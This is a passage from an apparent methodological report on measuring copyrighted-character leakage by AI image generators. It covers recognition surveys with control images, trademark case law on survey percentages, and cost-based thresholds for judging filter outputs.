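A second set of results came out in October 2026 from VN.ai, a company that checks generators for copyrighted characters. VN.ai tested 15 popular systems, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian film site's summary of a report in the trade paper Deadline. All 15, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, produced a protected character at least once when the user had not named it. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters more often than any other system.

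"At least once" is a weak standard unless the number of requests is known. A system that produces the character in 1% of requests has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent requests, and a more than 99% chance in 500. With enough requests, even a very good filter would fail this standard, as a very bad one would. Фильм Про does not give the number of requests or explain how VN.ai decided that an image showed a character.

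The two percentages in the summary measure what VN.ai calls brand safety, meaning how often a system put a known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs, so they are not leak rates either. Midjourney did this for 37% of text requests, and MiniMax H3 did it in 55% of cases when it made a video from an uploaded picture. If every breach showed a protected character, Midjourney's leak rate on those requests was at least 37%. But some of the requests may have named the character or asked for the unsuitable scene, so the figure doesn't show how often Midjourney leaks characters in ordinary use and can't be compared with Sony AI's 28%.

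VN.ai also found that Seedance had improved considerably after Hollywood studios sent ByteDance formal demands to stop. In February 2026, clips from Seedance 2.0 spread widely online, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reported that the company was strengthening its safeguards. In August, ByteDance agreed with the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, to improve protections in its image and video models, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance strikes global deal with Hollywood to protect IP in generative AI*. Better filters are a likely explanation for the improvement, but the generator also changed between versions.

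VN.ai has a more direct commercial interest in its results than Sony AI does. The launch announcement from its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), describes supplying studios and talent agencies with forensic reports on how accurately AI models reproduce their characters and clients. The company was also exploring trials with major studios, and alarming results could help it sell these services. The ranking could still be right, and Midjourney's last place fits the 2024 trial by Tom's Hardware, in which Midjourney never refused a request for a character. But ARCOS Labs' recognition software is proprietary, and the published summary of VN.ai's survey doesn't give outsiders enough information to recalculate any of its results. They can recalculate part of Sony AI's result from its published figures.

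### Systems released since March

Sony AI's figures already describe an older generation of products. OpenAI has retired both of its models that Sony AI tested. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of synthetic images, cites Google's February announcement of Nano Banana 2, made a month before Sony AI tested the original, and a test of OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. Apart from VN.ai's survey, there is little public evidence on how often the newest systems produce protected characters, and none of it is as detailed as the March test.

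Newer systems are not necessarily safer. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, reran a set of disinformation tests on six image generators for the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, a few months after the first round, and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. Their tests covered fake election images, which involve different filters, so the result can't be applied directly to characters. A newer generator may also be able to draw more characters and follow descriptions more closely, so its leak rate could rise even if the company didn't change the filter.

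## Running a recognition survey with a control image

A judge compares an image with a target sheet to decide whether it shows the character. Whether the character is recognizable is a separate question, about what people see when nobody has told them what to look for. CopyCat's human labellers disagreed about some pictures even though they knew which characters the test covered. A survey is hardly necessary for a colour picture of Mickey riding a bicycle. But if two of three labellers see Mickey in a pencil sketch of a mouse, their vote is weak evidence of how many other people would.

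A recognition survey measures the share of people who recognize a protected character in an image. One group sees the test image and another sees a control image, which is similar but lacks the character's distinctive features. Both groups answer the same questions. Net recognition is the share who name the character in the test image minus the share who name it in the control.

### Eveready and Squirt

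American trademark lawyers have used surveys for decades to find out whether buyers would mistake one company's product for another's. In The Trademark Reporter (2023), Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer who commissioned many such surveys for brand owners, traces the history of the two main formats, which are both named after court cases.

Union Carbide made Eveready batteries, and another company imported lamps labelled "Ever-Ready". Interviewers showed people one of the lamps and asked who put it out, what made them think so, and what else the same company put out. Only 0.6% named Union Carbide, but 54.6% said the company behind the lamp also made batteries. In 1976 an appeals court accepted this as evidence that people connected the lamp with the battery maker. An Eveready survey still shows people one item and asks an open question about its source.

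The Squirt format comes from a 1980 dispute over the soft drinks Squirt and Quirst. People in Chicago heard radio advertisements for both and then said whether they thought the same company made them. Modern versions usually show the original product first and then a separate group of products that includes the disputed one.

Swann finds serious faults in both original surveys. Eveready was so famous for batteries that respondents were likely to say "batteries" when asked about the lamp maker's other products, and the survey had no control to measure how often this happened. The Squirt survey used only two names, which suggested a connection between them, and respondents heard the names even though shoppers chose the product by sight.

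The Eveready format suits character recognition better because it shows respondents the image as a user would see it, without an official picture beside it, and asks an open question that doesn't name the character. CopyCat's machine judges were less accurate when their instructions included the name, and the name may well influence people too.

Squirt displays also encourage people to choose the closest match. *Survey Says . . . Yes!*, a law-firm paper by Harris and Eidem Heinze, describes a handbag case in which people saw four of the claimant's bags and then four others. Only one of the second four had the same two colours and silver hearts. The court concluded that the survey had tested whether people could pick the most obvious match. Likewise, someone who has just seen an official picture of Mickey may pick the roundest-eared of four cartoon mice, even if none is Mickey.

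The Eveready format's drawback is that people have to recall the character without help. Isaacson and Botner, writing in The Trademark Reporter (2021), distinguish unaided awareness (people name a brand after hearing only the product category) from aided awareness (people say they have heard of a brand after someone names it). They found that an Eveready survey can detect confusion with a brand that few people name unaided, but detects little if few people know the brand even when prompted.

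An exact copy of an obscure character could therefore have net recognition close to zero. For such characters, the tester can survey an audience that knows them or use a Squirt design with a control group. The tester should report the Squirt result as resemblance, since people who have just seen an official picture don't have to recognize the character from memory.

### Asking who, not who made it

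The question "Who makes this?" doesn't work for a generated picture, because someone who recognizes Mickey could reasonably answer "Disney", "an AI" or "no idea".

Asking about permission causes a similar problem, as a case about Bob Marley T-shirts shows. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, by Judge Smith (2015), upheld a verdict that the shirts were likely to confuse people about whether Marley's heirs had sponsored them. According to the blog post *None but Bob Marley's heirs can free our minds* (2015), interviewers showed 509 people in shopping malls either a shirt with Marley's picture or one with an unknown man with dreadlocks. When asked who had approved the shirt, 37% of the first group named Marley, "the person on the shirt" or his heirs or agents, and 20% of the control group gave the equivalent answer. People could say that the man on the shirt had approved it without knowing who he was,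 so their answers are relevant to sponsorship but don't measure recognition.

The question "What does this bring to mind?" is too broad. As Swann points out, Pepsi brings Coke to mind for many people who know that different companies make them. Similarly, a picture of any plumber might bring Mario to mind.

Even an open question can suggest an answer. The main guide to surveys for American judges is the *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. It gives the example of asking which company or store puts out a shirt. That wording rules out an individual or a website. "Which character is this?" has the same fault, because it implies that the figure is an existing character.

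The questions below go from general to specific, as the guide recommends.

| Order | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Please describe this picture." | Shows what people notice without help, including figures in the background |
| 2 | "Who or what does it show? If you don't know, please say so." | Provides the main answer |
| 3 | "What makes you say that?" | Reveals clues such as lettering in the picture |
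| 4 | For people who gave a name: "Is it that character, a different one that looks similar, or don't you know?" | Separates recognition from resemblance |
| 5 | "Which of these characters have you heard of?" | Measures aided awareness |

An answer to question 1 or 2 counts if it names the character. The software should prevent people from changing those answers later, because the list in question 5 contains the name.

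Closed questions have to come after open ones because a list reminds people of answers they wouldn't have thought of. Diamond and colleagues cite a survey about the most important thing for children to learn. When "to think for themselves" was one of five options, 62% chose it, but only 5% gave that answer to an open question. People also tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserts, which inflated agreement by about 10% across a number of studies. "Is this Mickey Mouse?" is therefore a poor main question, though a control group would remove some of the inflation.

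Offering "don't know" as an answer reduces guessing. According to the guide, an explicit option commonly increases the proportion choosing it by 20–25%, with little change in the relative proportions of the other answers. A stricter method is to ask whether people recognize the figure, then ask only those who say yes to name it. However, some people who know the name may say no to avoid the second question. The wording in question 2 is a reasonable compromise.

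Answers to question 3 need careful handling because people often can't say what made them recognize something and may invent a plausible reason. Swann reports that Diamond considers such questions unnecessary when a survey has a proper control, but Swann still includes them because some courts value the answers. In a character survey, the answers can also reveal problems, such as a signature or scrap of text that gave the name away.

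### Choosing the people

The population is the group whose recognition the survey is meant to measure, and the choice of population can change the result considerably. Suppose 90% of adults who play console games would name a certain game heroine, but only 20% of other adults would. If players make up 30% of adults, accurate surveys would find that 41% of all adults name her, compared with 90% of players.

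For a generator open to the public, the best respondents are usually adults who use the internet in the country named on the target sheet. They include both the people who generate images and the people who see them online. A survey of only fans overstates how recognizable the image is to everyone else. Diamond and colleagues describe the same problem in a running-shoe case that sampled spectators and participants at running events, who probably knew the designs unusually well. A company could create the opposite bias by surveying mostly people too old to have grown up with the character. If the generator is for children, or the character is known mainly to them, the survey needs to include children, with simpler wording and their parents' consent.

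Recruiting too broadly is better than recruiting too narrowly, provided the survey records each respondent's group. The tester can then report the recognition rate among all adults as the main result and the rate among console players separately.

According to the guide, most American trademark surveys now use online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for pay. These panels are not random samples of the public. They are usually good enough for measuring a difference between two randomly assigned groups, but weaker for estimating an exact share of the population. Net recognition is such a difference, but its size still depends on how many panel members know the character. The tester should therefore set quotas for age and for viewing or gaming habits, as well as the usual ones for sex and region. Weighting the answers can correct for having too few older people in the panel, but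 not for older members who spend an unusual amount of time online.

Screening questions, which decide who takes part, must not reveal the survey's subject. The guide describes a survey that asked doctors whether they prescribed particular drugs and then what "XL" brought to mind. The court found that the screening had led the doctors to think of a product name. A character survey can ask about a dozen kinds of entertainment, but it should not begin by asking who has watched a Disney film. Including an invented streaming service helps to catch people who tick everything.

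Neither respondents nor any interviewers should know who is paying for the survey or why. The sponsor's name can appear in unexpected places, such as a web address or the name of an image file. A pilot with 25 to 75 people is a good way to find these leaks and any confusing questions.

Online panels also need checks for careless and fraudulent answers. Diamond and colleagues list tests to screen out automated programs, technical checks for people who answer twice, and the removal of anyone who types nonsense. Some researchers also drop people who finish in less than a third of the median time, though according to the guide there is no agreed cut-off. Many experts exclude anyone who has recently taken a similar survey. The tester should fix these rules in advance, apply them equally to both groups and keep the excluded answers so that others can check how leaving them out affects the results.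 "I don't know" should not be treated as a sign of inattention, because it is a valid answer.

Looking for nonsense answers can catch bored respondents, but not those who use a chatbot. A chatbot shown the images will probably name the character in the test image and call the control "cartoon mouse". This raises net recognition, and subtracting the control group's rate doesn't correct the error because it mainly affects the test group. Interviewing some respondents in person would provide a check. The guide generally favors in-person interviews when people have to look at something under controlled conditions, though they cost far more.

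### Coding the answers

Coders should then sort the open answers into categories, using written rules and without knowing which image each person saw or who is paying for the survey. At least two people should code every answer so that the tester can report how often they agree. Courts sometimes accept a single coder because the other side can read the raw answers, but in one case the guide mentions, an expert counted 43% of answers as supporting a claim and the judge counted no more than 15%.

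For a test image of Mickey, the rules might look like this:

| Answer | Category |
|---|---|
| "Mickey Mouse", "Micky", "Mickey" | Names the character |
| "The mouse from Steamboat Willie" | Names the character, because the description fits only him |
| "A knock-off Mickey", "looks a bit like Mickey" | Resemblance, reported separately |
| "Minnie Mouse" | Another character |
| "Disney" | Owner only |
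| "A mouse", "a cartoon", "don't know" | Doesn't name the character |

The second row follows the Eveready case, where people identified the battery maker without knowing that its name was Union Carbide. Whoever runs the survey needs to decide how to count answers in the third row before it starts, because someone who writes "knock-off Mickey" has noticed the likeness but also concluded that the figure is not Mickey.

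### Making the control image

Some people will name Mickey when they see almost any cartoon mouse, and the control image measures how many do. According to Diamond and colleagues, a control should share as many characteristics as possible with the test item, except the one whose effect the survey is measuring.

The target sheet already separates the character's distinctive features from those shared with the genre. Suppose the test image is the pencil sketch that the sheet classed as borderline, which has the proportions of the 1940 Mickey. The control keeps the shared features, such as the white gloves, and the same pencil style, pose, background and size. It replaces the large round ears with small pointed ones and the rounded muzzle with a narrow snout, and removes the two big buttons.

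Editing the test image is usually a better way to make the control image than generating a new picture, which would differ in many accidental ways. Swann describes a survey about a property sign whose red, white and blue bars resembled those of the estate agency RE/MAX. 25.3% of people named RE/MAX when they saw the sign with the bars, although another company's name was written across it in large letters. When the researchers removed the red and blue bars, 2.7% did. The signs were otherwise alike, so the bars must have caused nearly all the difference.

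If a clumsy edit leaves the control looking unfinished, people may assume that it isn't a professional character and stop trying to name it. For familiarity surveys, the guide similarly warns against a control that is less attractive than the test item. In a pilot, a few people can rate how finished each image looks.

The control must not be another famous character either. People who see Jerry from *Tom and Jerry* will say "Jerry", so hardly any will guess Mickey, and the survey will underestimate how many people name Mickey just by guessing.

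Suppose 62% of people name Mickey when they see the pencil sketch. The table shows how the choice of control could change the result.

| Control image | Name Mickey in the control | Net recognition |
|---|---|---|
| A kettle in the same pencil style | 0% | 62 points |
| A mouse without Mickey's distinctive features | 12% | 50 points |
| The same mouse with Mickey's ears | 40% | 22 points |
| The 1928 Mickey | 60% | 2 points |

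The kettle is too different from Mickey to be a good control. It only shows that people don't say "Mickey" at random, and the result still counts everyone who would say it about any mouse. The mouse with Mickey's ears is too similar because it keeps one of the features the survey is supposed to test. Using the kettle would help a rights holder, while using the mouse with Mickey's ears would help a company defending its filter.

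Lawyers have argued over the same choice in product design cases. Harris and Eidem Heinze describe a dispute over the red wax that drips down the neck of a Maker's Mark bourbon bottle. The rival's survey used a control bottle that also had a red wax seal but no drips. The court thought this bottle might itself confuse people, which would make net confusion look too low.

In a case about Kind snack bars, the claimant said six elements together made its wrapper distinctive, but the control in its survey had none of them. The survey therefore could not show whether the whole design caused the confusion or only one ordinary element, such as the transparent front. The court said the survey might have overestimated confusion, and gave it little weight.

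But a control that has little in common with the disputed item can be useful as an extra check. In a watch case, people saw either the disputed watch or one of two controls, a Timex and a Movado. The defendant objected that the controls had nothing in common with the disputed watch except being watches. The court accepted them because they showed that ten seconds was long enough for people to notice both a brand name and a design.

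A character survey can make a similar check by showing an official picture of Mickey to a third group. If only 80% of that group name him, some of the people who didn't name him in the sketch probably couldn't name him in any picture. The makers of Teflon used such benchmarks to show that people saw the name as a brand. In their survey, 68% called Teflon a brand name, compared with 75% for Jell-O and 13% for aspirin.

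Two close controls can show which features people respond to. In a case about striped shoes, Adidas tested one control with the disputed elements removed and another with stripes added back. In the Mickey example, the share of respondents who name him rises from 12% to 40% when the control mouse has his ears, so the ears alone account for 28 of the 50 points.

The choice of which features to keep in the control image matters if someone wants to use the survey in an argument about copyright. The public-domain Mickey of 1928 has the same round ears as later versions. A tester measuring overall recognition should remove the ears from the control, since they help people recognize him, but a tester measuring how much recognition comes from features that are still protected should leave them in. For Snow White, this second kind of control would keep the features that come from the fairy tale. The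 tester should state which question the control was designed to answer.

### A worked example

Suppose 400 people take the survey, and a computer randomly assigns 200 to the pencil sketch and 200 to a control mouse without Mickey's features. In the test group, 124 people name Mickey, or 62%. In the control group, 24 do, or 12%. The calculation includes everyone who passed the quality checks, even those who answered "don't know".

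net recognition = 62% − 12% = 50 points

Different samples of people would give slightly different results. The standard error measures how large those chance differences tend to be:

standard error = √[(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) + (0.12 × 0.88 / 200)] = 0.041

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, so the interval runs from about 42 to 58 points. With 100 people in each group the margin would be about 11 points, and with 800 it would be about 4.

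This formula assumes random samples of the population, but Diamond and colleagues cite survey methodologists who accept it as an approximation for panels, as long as the panel is balanced on whatever affects the answers. The interval also doesn't account for the error from a badly chosen control. Adding Mickey's ears to the control mouse changed the result by 28 points, more than three times the margin.

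Net recognition of 50 points means that Mickey's distinctive features raised the share of people naming him by 50 points, not that exactly half of them recognized him. Some of the 12% who would say "Mickey" about any mouse probably did recognize him in the sketch, and the subtraction removes them too. If people who don't recognize the sketch guess "Mickey" 12% of the time, the share who recognized him is (0.62 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 57%. The simple difference is the safer main result because it is lower and doesn't depend on an assumption about who guesses.

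### Which outputs to show

A survey of one image doesn't measure how recognizable the character is in the others that got past the filter. If a rights holder picks the five best likenesses out of 100 borderline outputs, high net recognition shows only that those five are recognizable. That can be enough in a dispute about those five images, and each should then have its own control image and group of 400 people. To describe the filter's output in general, the survey needs a random sample of images as well as a balanced group of people.

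The tester first lists every image delivered in the main test, then draws a random sample from the list before anyone chooses favourites. Diamond and colleagues explain that when sampling people, each person must have a known chance of selection, and the analysis must correct for any differences in those chances. The same rule applies to images.

Suppose a test delivered 1,000 images, and the judges classed 60 as clear cases of Mickey, 40 as borderline and 900 as something else. A random sample of 40 would contain only one or two borderline images. The tester could instead draw 10 clear images, 20 borderline ones and 10 of the rest. If the three groups average 85, 45 and 1 points of net recognition, the plain average of the 40 images is 44 points. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 images gives about 8 points. The three separate averages are more informative than either overall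 average, because they show whether people see Mickey where the judges did.

The number of images matters as much as the number of people. Suppose net recognition varies from one borderline image to another with a standard deviation of 25 points. A survey of a single random image could then miss the average for all of them by almost 50 points, however many people took part. Dividing 400 people among 20 images gives a margin of error of about 13 points, and using 40 images reduces it to about 11. But with 40 images, only five people see each test image and five see its control, which is far too few to measure recognition of any single image. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to measure individual images or the average.

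Each sampled image needs its own control. Researchers can save money by showing each person several images, provided the images show different characters and appear in random order. Nobody should see both a test image and its control, because the comparison would reveal which features matter. People should see each image at the size the product delivers and for as long as they like, since users can do the same.

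### When any mouse looks like Mickey

A company can object that Mickey's fame brings him to mind for any cartoon mouse, so the survey measures his fame rather than how much the picture resembles him. There is good evidence that fame has this effect. Swann describes a survey about the cooking spray Pan-Lite in which 45% of the people who recalled a brand name called it Pam, the market leader. When a different rival replaced Pan-Lite in the display, 7% still said Pam. Swann also recalls that about 5% of people in Adidas's surveys attributed shoes with two or four stripes to Nike, which is known for a different logo.

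The control image largely resolves this objection because fame affects both groups. In the Pam survey, subtracting the 7% left 38 points that the market leader's fame could not explain. Each character needs its own control because people will guess Mickey far more often than an obscure cartoon mouse.

A control doesn't correct for people who see part of a familiar design and fill in the rest. In one of the Adidas surveys, 41% of people thought Adidas had made or authorized a shoe with four stripes, although its own design has three. Swann, who represented Adidas, suggests that some people may have seen four stripes and remembered three. Similarly, someone who sees two round ears may report seeing Mickey even when the rest of the figure is quite different. Most people who see the control don't see such ears, so these answers still count toward net recognition.

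Whether the image should count as a missed output depends on whether people sincerely take the figure for Mickey. If they do, he is recognizable to them, whatever the artist left out, though the judges still have to check the picture against the target sheet. Question 4 helps show what people believe. If most of the 62% say that the figure is Mickey himself, the company's objection is weak. If half of them say that it is a different character who looks similar, counting the image as a missed output would be hard to defend.

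## Choosing the recognition threshold

In the worked example, the pencil sketch of Mickey had a net recognition of 50 points. To decide whether that is enough to count as a picture of him, someone has to choose a recognition threshold, the level above which an output counts as showing the character. The threshold can be given in points of net recognition or as the corresponding score from the judge. None of the rulings on image generators described so far sets such a level. One possible source is trademark law, where courts have discussed survey percentages for decades.

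### Percentages in trademark cases

American courts ask whether an "appreciable number" of ordinary buyers are likely to be confused, but the law sets no fixed percentage. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano et al., 2023) puts the usual threshold in practice at 20–25%, and sometimes as low as 15%.

The 15% figure is often traced to James Burrough v. Sign of the Beefeater (1976), in which the maker of Beefeater gin sued a restaurant. When interviewers asked who sponsored the restaurant, 15% of respondents mentioned the gin. The trial judge called that a small percentage, but the appeals court disagreed, as Swann recounts in Diamond and Swann's *Trademark and Deceptive Advertising Surveys* (2012).

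| Case | Survey result | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the Beefeater (1976) | 15% connected the restaurant with the gin | Not a small share |
| Exxon v. Texas Motor Exchange (1980) | About 15% associated a "Texon" sign with Exxon | A high possibility of confusion |
| Squirt (1980) | 34% in one survey and 23% in another thought one company made both drinks | Infringement |
| WINEBUD | 24% connected a planned wine brand with the brewer of Budweiser | Confusion likely |

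Some would accept a lower threshold. According to the Ninth Circuit (2011), an expert witness in Levi Strauss v. Abercrombie, a dispute over stitching on jeans, acknowledged that a valid survey showing 10% confusion would be "problematic" for a trademark owner. Managing IP's *How valuable are trade mark surveys?* reports that Vanessa Gilmore, a federal judge in Texas, had found rates of 7% to 21% accepted as sufficient. Swann thinks less than 10%, after subtracting the control, may be enough in an Eveready survey, but a Squirt survey may need more.

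These figures are not pass marks, because a survey is only one piece of evidence among several. Swann found only 26 decisions in ten years in which an Eveready survey openly affected the result. Beebe and colleagues criticize the appeals court in the Eveready case for comparing the survey percentages with those from earlier cases, where the surveys had asked different people different questions.

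### Gross and net confusion

Another problem with the 15% figure, pointed out by the trademark lawyer David Bernstein, is that several of the cases behind it date from before survey experts routinely used controls. Their percentages measure gross confusion, which includes people who would have given the same answer whatever they saw. Modern surveys report net confusion, calculated by subtracting the control group's rate.

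The old percentages are a poor basis for a threshold in points of net recognition, because they can't be converted into net ones. In the Beefeater survey, for example, nobody ran a control with a restaurant sign that lacked the disputed name. If 8% of people had still mentioned the gin in that control, net confusion would have been 7 points, but the 8% is hypothetical, and the amount to subtract varies widely between surveys. Swann recalls a recent survey for a dominant brand in which that amount exceeded 40%. In the Kargo Global case (2007), 80% of people in both the test and control groups gave answers that suggested confusion.

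In the company's survey for the Booking.com case, which the Supreme Court decided in 2020, 74.8% of people considered "Booking.com" a brand name, but 33% said the same of "Washingmachine.com", which no company uses. Subtracting the second figure from the first lowers the result to about 42 points.

In the Mickey survey, 12% of people named Mickey when they saw the control mouse, which had none of his distinctive features. A threshold of 10% gross recognition would therefore have counted the control mouse as Mickey.

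### Fame in Apple v. Samsung

Much higher percentages come from disputes about fame. Under American law, the owner of a famous mark can object to uses that weaken it even if they confuse nobody. To count as famous, the mark must be widely recognized by the general public of the United States, which the Ninth Circuit has described as being a "household name".

In the Northern District of California's *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al* (2014), Apple claimed that the look of the iPhone was famous in this sense and that Samsung's phones weakened it. In Apple's June 2011 survey, by Samsung's account, fewer than 64% of likely phone buyers recognized the design. Samsung said this was too low, citing 65% from an earlier case about the Nissan name and 75% from a leading treatise.

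Giri and Herscovici (2023) write in *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* that Apple defended a 65% threshold and Samsung a 75% threshold, but the court's order attributes both figures to Samsung. Apple argued that advertising and press coverage could prove fame without a survey.

Neither 65% nor 75% was a legal minimum. In the Nissan case, 65% recognition and $898 million in sales were enough to leave the question of fame open for trial, and the 75% was the treatise's proposal. Before the trial in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al* (2012), the Northern District of California called fame "a close question" but let the claim go to the jury because the law does not require survey results. The jury found for Apple on two versions of the iPhone design. An appeals court reversed that part of the verdict in 2015 because the designs were functional, according to Fish & Richardson's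 *Trade Dress Not Protectable If It Serves Any Purpose Other Than Source*, so the case set no minimum for fame.

Samsung's other objections are more useful to someone testing a filter. The survey covered phone buyers instead of the general public, and it took place eleven months after Samsung entered the market. A new film could raise recognition of a character within weeks, so a threshold based on a survey should be reported with the survey's date and population.

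### Why the percentages can't be copied

Fame, recognition and confusion can differ for the same drawing. Suppose 90% of adults can name Mickey from an official picture, 62% name him in the pencil sketch, and 10% think Disney approved the sketch. The 90% reflects his fame and the 10% reflects confusion. Only the 62%, minus the control rate, measures whether people recognize him in the sketch.

A fame threshold of 65% of adults would exclude many characters altogether. If only 41% of adults can name a game heroine, even an exact copy of her would not meet it. For a character like her, the tester can set the threshold as a share of the net recognition of an official picture. If the official picture scores 41 points and an output scores 30, the output has about 73% of the official picture's recognition.

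The confusion percentages are low because courts are deciding whether a seller is harming enough buyers to justify a remedy. Misleading 15% of customers may be enough to stop a restaurant from using a name. But a picture doesn't necessarily show Mickey if 15% of people see him in it and the rest see only a mouse.

Even laws about misleading consumers treat the same percentage differently. In a note on Sinatro v. Barilla, decided in September 2026, the legal scholar Tushnet writes that deceiving well under half of consumers can be enough when a competitor sues under federal law, but that consumers who sue can't use surveys in the same way.

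### How sure people are

Two images can have the same net recognition even though people are certain about one and partly guessing about the other. Beebe and colleagues ran experiments on this with the standard trademark survey formats. They recruited people online, repeated surveys modelled on real disputes, then asked people how likely they thought their answer was to be correct.

In a Squirt survey, 102 people saw two flavoured vodkas whose bottles both carried a picture of lips. When asked who made them, 24.5% said the same company, which would be enough for many courts. After the researchers removed those who were guessing or thought their answer only "somewhat likely", 15.7% remained. Only 2% said it was "definitely" the same company.

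The drop was much larger in an Eveready survey about WINEBUD. Of 1,034 people, 183 (17.7%) connected the name with Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Budweiser. But 81 of the 183 said they were just guessing, and another 64 thought their answer only somewhat likely to be correct. Excluding both groups leaves 38 people, or 3.7% of the sample.

These experiments had no control groups because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of asking about certainty. A control group would have removed some of the same guesses that asking about certainty removes.

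Respondents' uncertainty may also make results hard to repeat. In a survey for a lawsuit over the snack name "Pretzel Crisps", 55% of people called it a brand name. When Beebe and colleagues repeated the survey, 27% did, although results for six comparison terms were similar in both surveys. Nearly half of the respondents to the repeat survey were unsure about "Pretzel Crisps". The researchers suspect that weak beliefs explain the difference but can't prove it. If they are right, a borderline picture of a character could score above the threshold in one survey and below it in the next.

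Asking about certainty doesn't always weaken a result. In 1921, Coca-Cola submitted the first survey in an American trademark case. People looked at twenty names, then later picked out the ones they had seen from a second set, in which "Chero-Cola" replaced "Coca-Cola". 28% wrongly recognized "Chero-Cola", and 82% of those people were "absolutely certain".

People will probably be surer about which character a picture shows than about who makes a product. In a commentary for The Trademark Reporter, Beebe and colleagues imagine a survey about AJAR, a new cleanser that isn't in shops yet. Respondents can't know who makes it, so "don't know" is the sensible answer, but few people choose that option in surveys. By contrast, someone looking at a picture of Mickey can see most of the relevant evidence.

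A character survey can include the question "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" right after people say who is in the picture, with the options "just guessing", "somewhat likely", "very likely" and "definitely". Beebe and colleagues found these options more informative than a single seven-point scale, which doesn't show who is guessing, or a slider from 0 to 100, on which any cut-off is arbitrary.

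They suggest counting only the top two answers, partly because people are more likely to act on strong beliefs when they shop. That reason matters less for recognition, but excluding guesses still makes sense. The rule has to apply to both groups. Suppose 48% of the people who see the pencil sketch name Mickey and are sure of it, and 3% of the control group do. Net recognition then drops only from 50 points to 45. If another sketch dropped from 50 points to 20, the tester would have good reason to call it borderline.

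### Matching the judge's score to the survey

Surveying every output would cost too much, so the tester surveys a graded set of images and uses the results to interpret the judge's scores. The set runs from generic figures to near copies and should include real outputs as well as edited drawings, since the drawings may differ from what the generator produces. Every image gets a control, as in any recognition survey.

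The judge also has to produce a score instead of a plain yes or no. The score could be the output's similarity to reference pictures, or the share of features on the target sheet that the judge finds. The invented example below uses scores from 0 to 100.

| Image | Judge's score | Net recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse in short trousers with two big buttons | 25 | 4 points |
| Mouse with large round ears | 50 | 28 points |
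| Pencil sketch with the proportions of the 1940 Mickey | 65 | 50 points |
| Watercolour of Mickey with a flesh-coloured face | 80 | 75 points |
| Colour picture close to a film still | 95 | 86 points |

The tester plots net recognition against the score and draws a rising line through the data. On this line, a threshold of 50 points corresponds to a score of 65, and one of 25 points to about 47.

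A real survey needs more than the five images used here to explain the method. Two images with a score of 65 may differ widely in how many people recognize them, so the survey needs several images at each level, especially near the likely cut-off. In the earlier example, the margin for 20 borderline images was 13 points. An error of that size in the line would move the cut-off by about 8 points on the judge's scale.

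The threshold will misclassify some images. A black silhouette of a head with two round ears has few of the features on the target sheet and might score 20, yet most people would think of Mickey. If the survey finds many such images, the score is a poor guide to recognition and the tester needs a different judge. Each character also needs a separate threshold, because fewer people will name an obscure character at the same score.

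### Setting the cut-off from costs

The choice of threshold depends on how bad a missed output is compared with a wrongful block. Suppose a share *r* of viewers see the character in a picture. Let M be the cost of delivering the picture if everyone sees the character, and W the cost of blocking it if nobody does. Delivering the picture then costs *r* × M, and blocking it costs (1 − *r*) × W. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

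*r* > W / (W + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed output is three times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 25%, and if a wrongful block is three times as bad, it is 75%. Net recognition can stand in for *r*, although it slightly underestimates the share who recognize the character.

The formula is simplified by treating harm as proportional to the number of people who see the character. It doesn't show how bad each kind of error is, so people who use it have to state that themselves. Someone who insists on a threshold of 15 points is in effect claiming that a missed output is nearly six times as bad as a wrongful block, and has to defend that claim instead of citing a case about gin.

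The tester should record the costs, survey results and cut-off before running the main test, and should exclude the surveyed images from that test. The invented results below show why. With the filter off, 1,000 requests produce 1,000 images. The filter then checks the same images, blocks 350 and delivers 650.

| Net recognition | Images with no filter | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 points | 480 | 12 | 468 |
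| 15–24 points | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 25–49 points | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 50–74 points | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| 75 points or more | 220 | 198 | 22 |

The next table shows the failure rates calculated from these counts. The wrongful block rate is the share of below-threshold images that the filter blocked.

| Threshold | Judge's score | Missed outputs | Leak rate | Miss rate | Wrongful block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
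| 15 points | 36 | 182 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| 25 points | 47 | 118 | 11.8% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| 50 points | 65 | 58 | 5.8% | 17.1% | 10.3% |
| 75 points | 80 | 22 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 19.5% |

The filter made the same decisions in every row, but its leak rate is eight times as high at the lowest threshold as at the highest. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing these results can make the filter look good or bad. Publishing all four rows, with the chosen one marked, lets readers who weigh the trade-offs differently find the result for the threshold they prefer.

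Reporting wrongful blocks at the same threshold also discourages bias in choosing it. A company that argues for 75 points gets a leak rate of 2.2%, but must then report that its filter blocked almost a fifth of the images that didn't count as Mickey.

These rates measure only recognition. The judges would still have to remove any image that shows a public-domain version of Mickey and correct for the machine judge's errors.

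### Low, high or three-way

Rights holders have good arguments for a low threshold. If a picture with 15 points of net recognition reaches a million people, about 150,000 of them see the character because of his distinctive features. In Swann's account, people recognize brands by matching a few prominent features to what they remember, much as they identify a bird from its feathers and wings, so a picture can leave out a lot and still bring the character to mind. A user can also rephrase a blocked request, but nobody can reliably withdraw a picture that has spread online.

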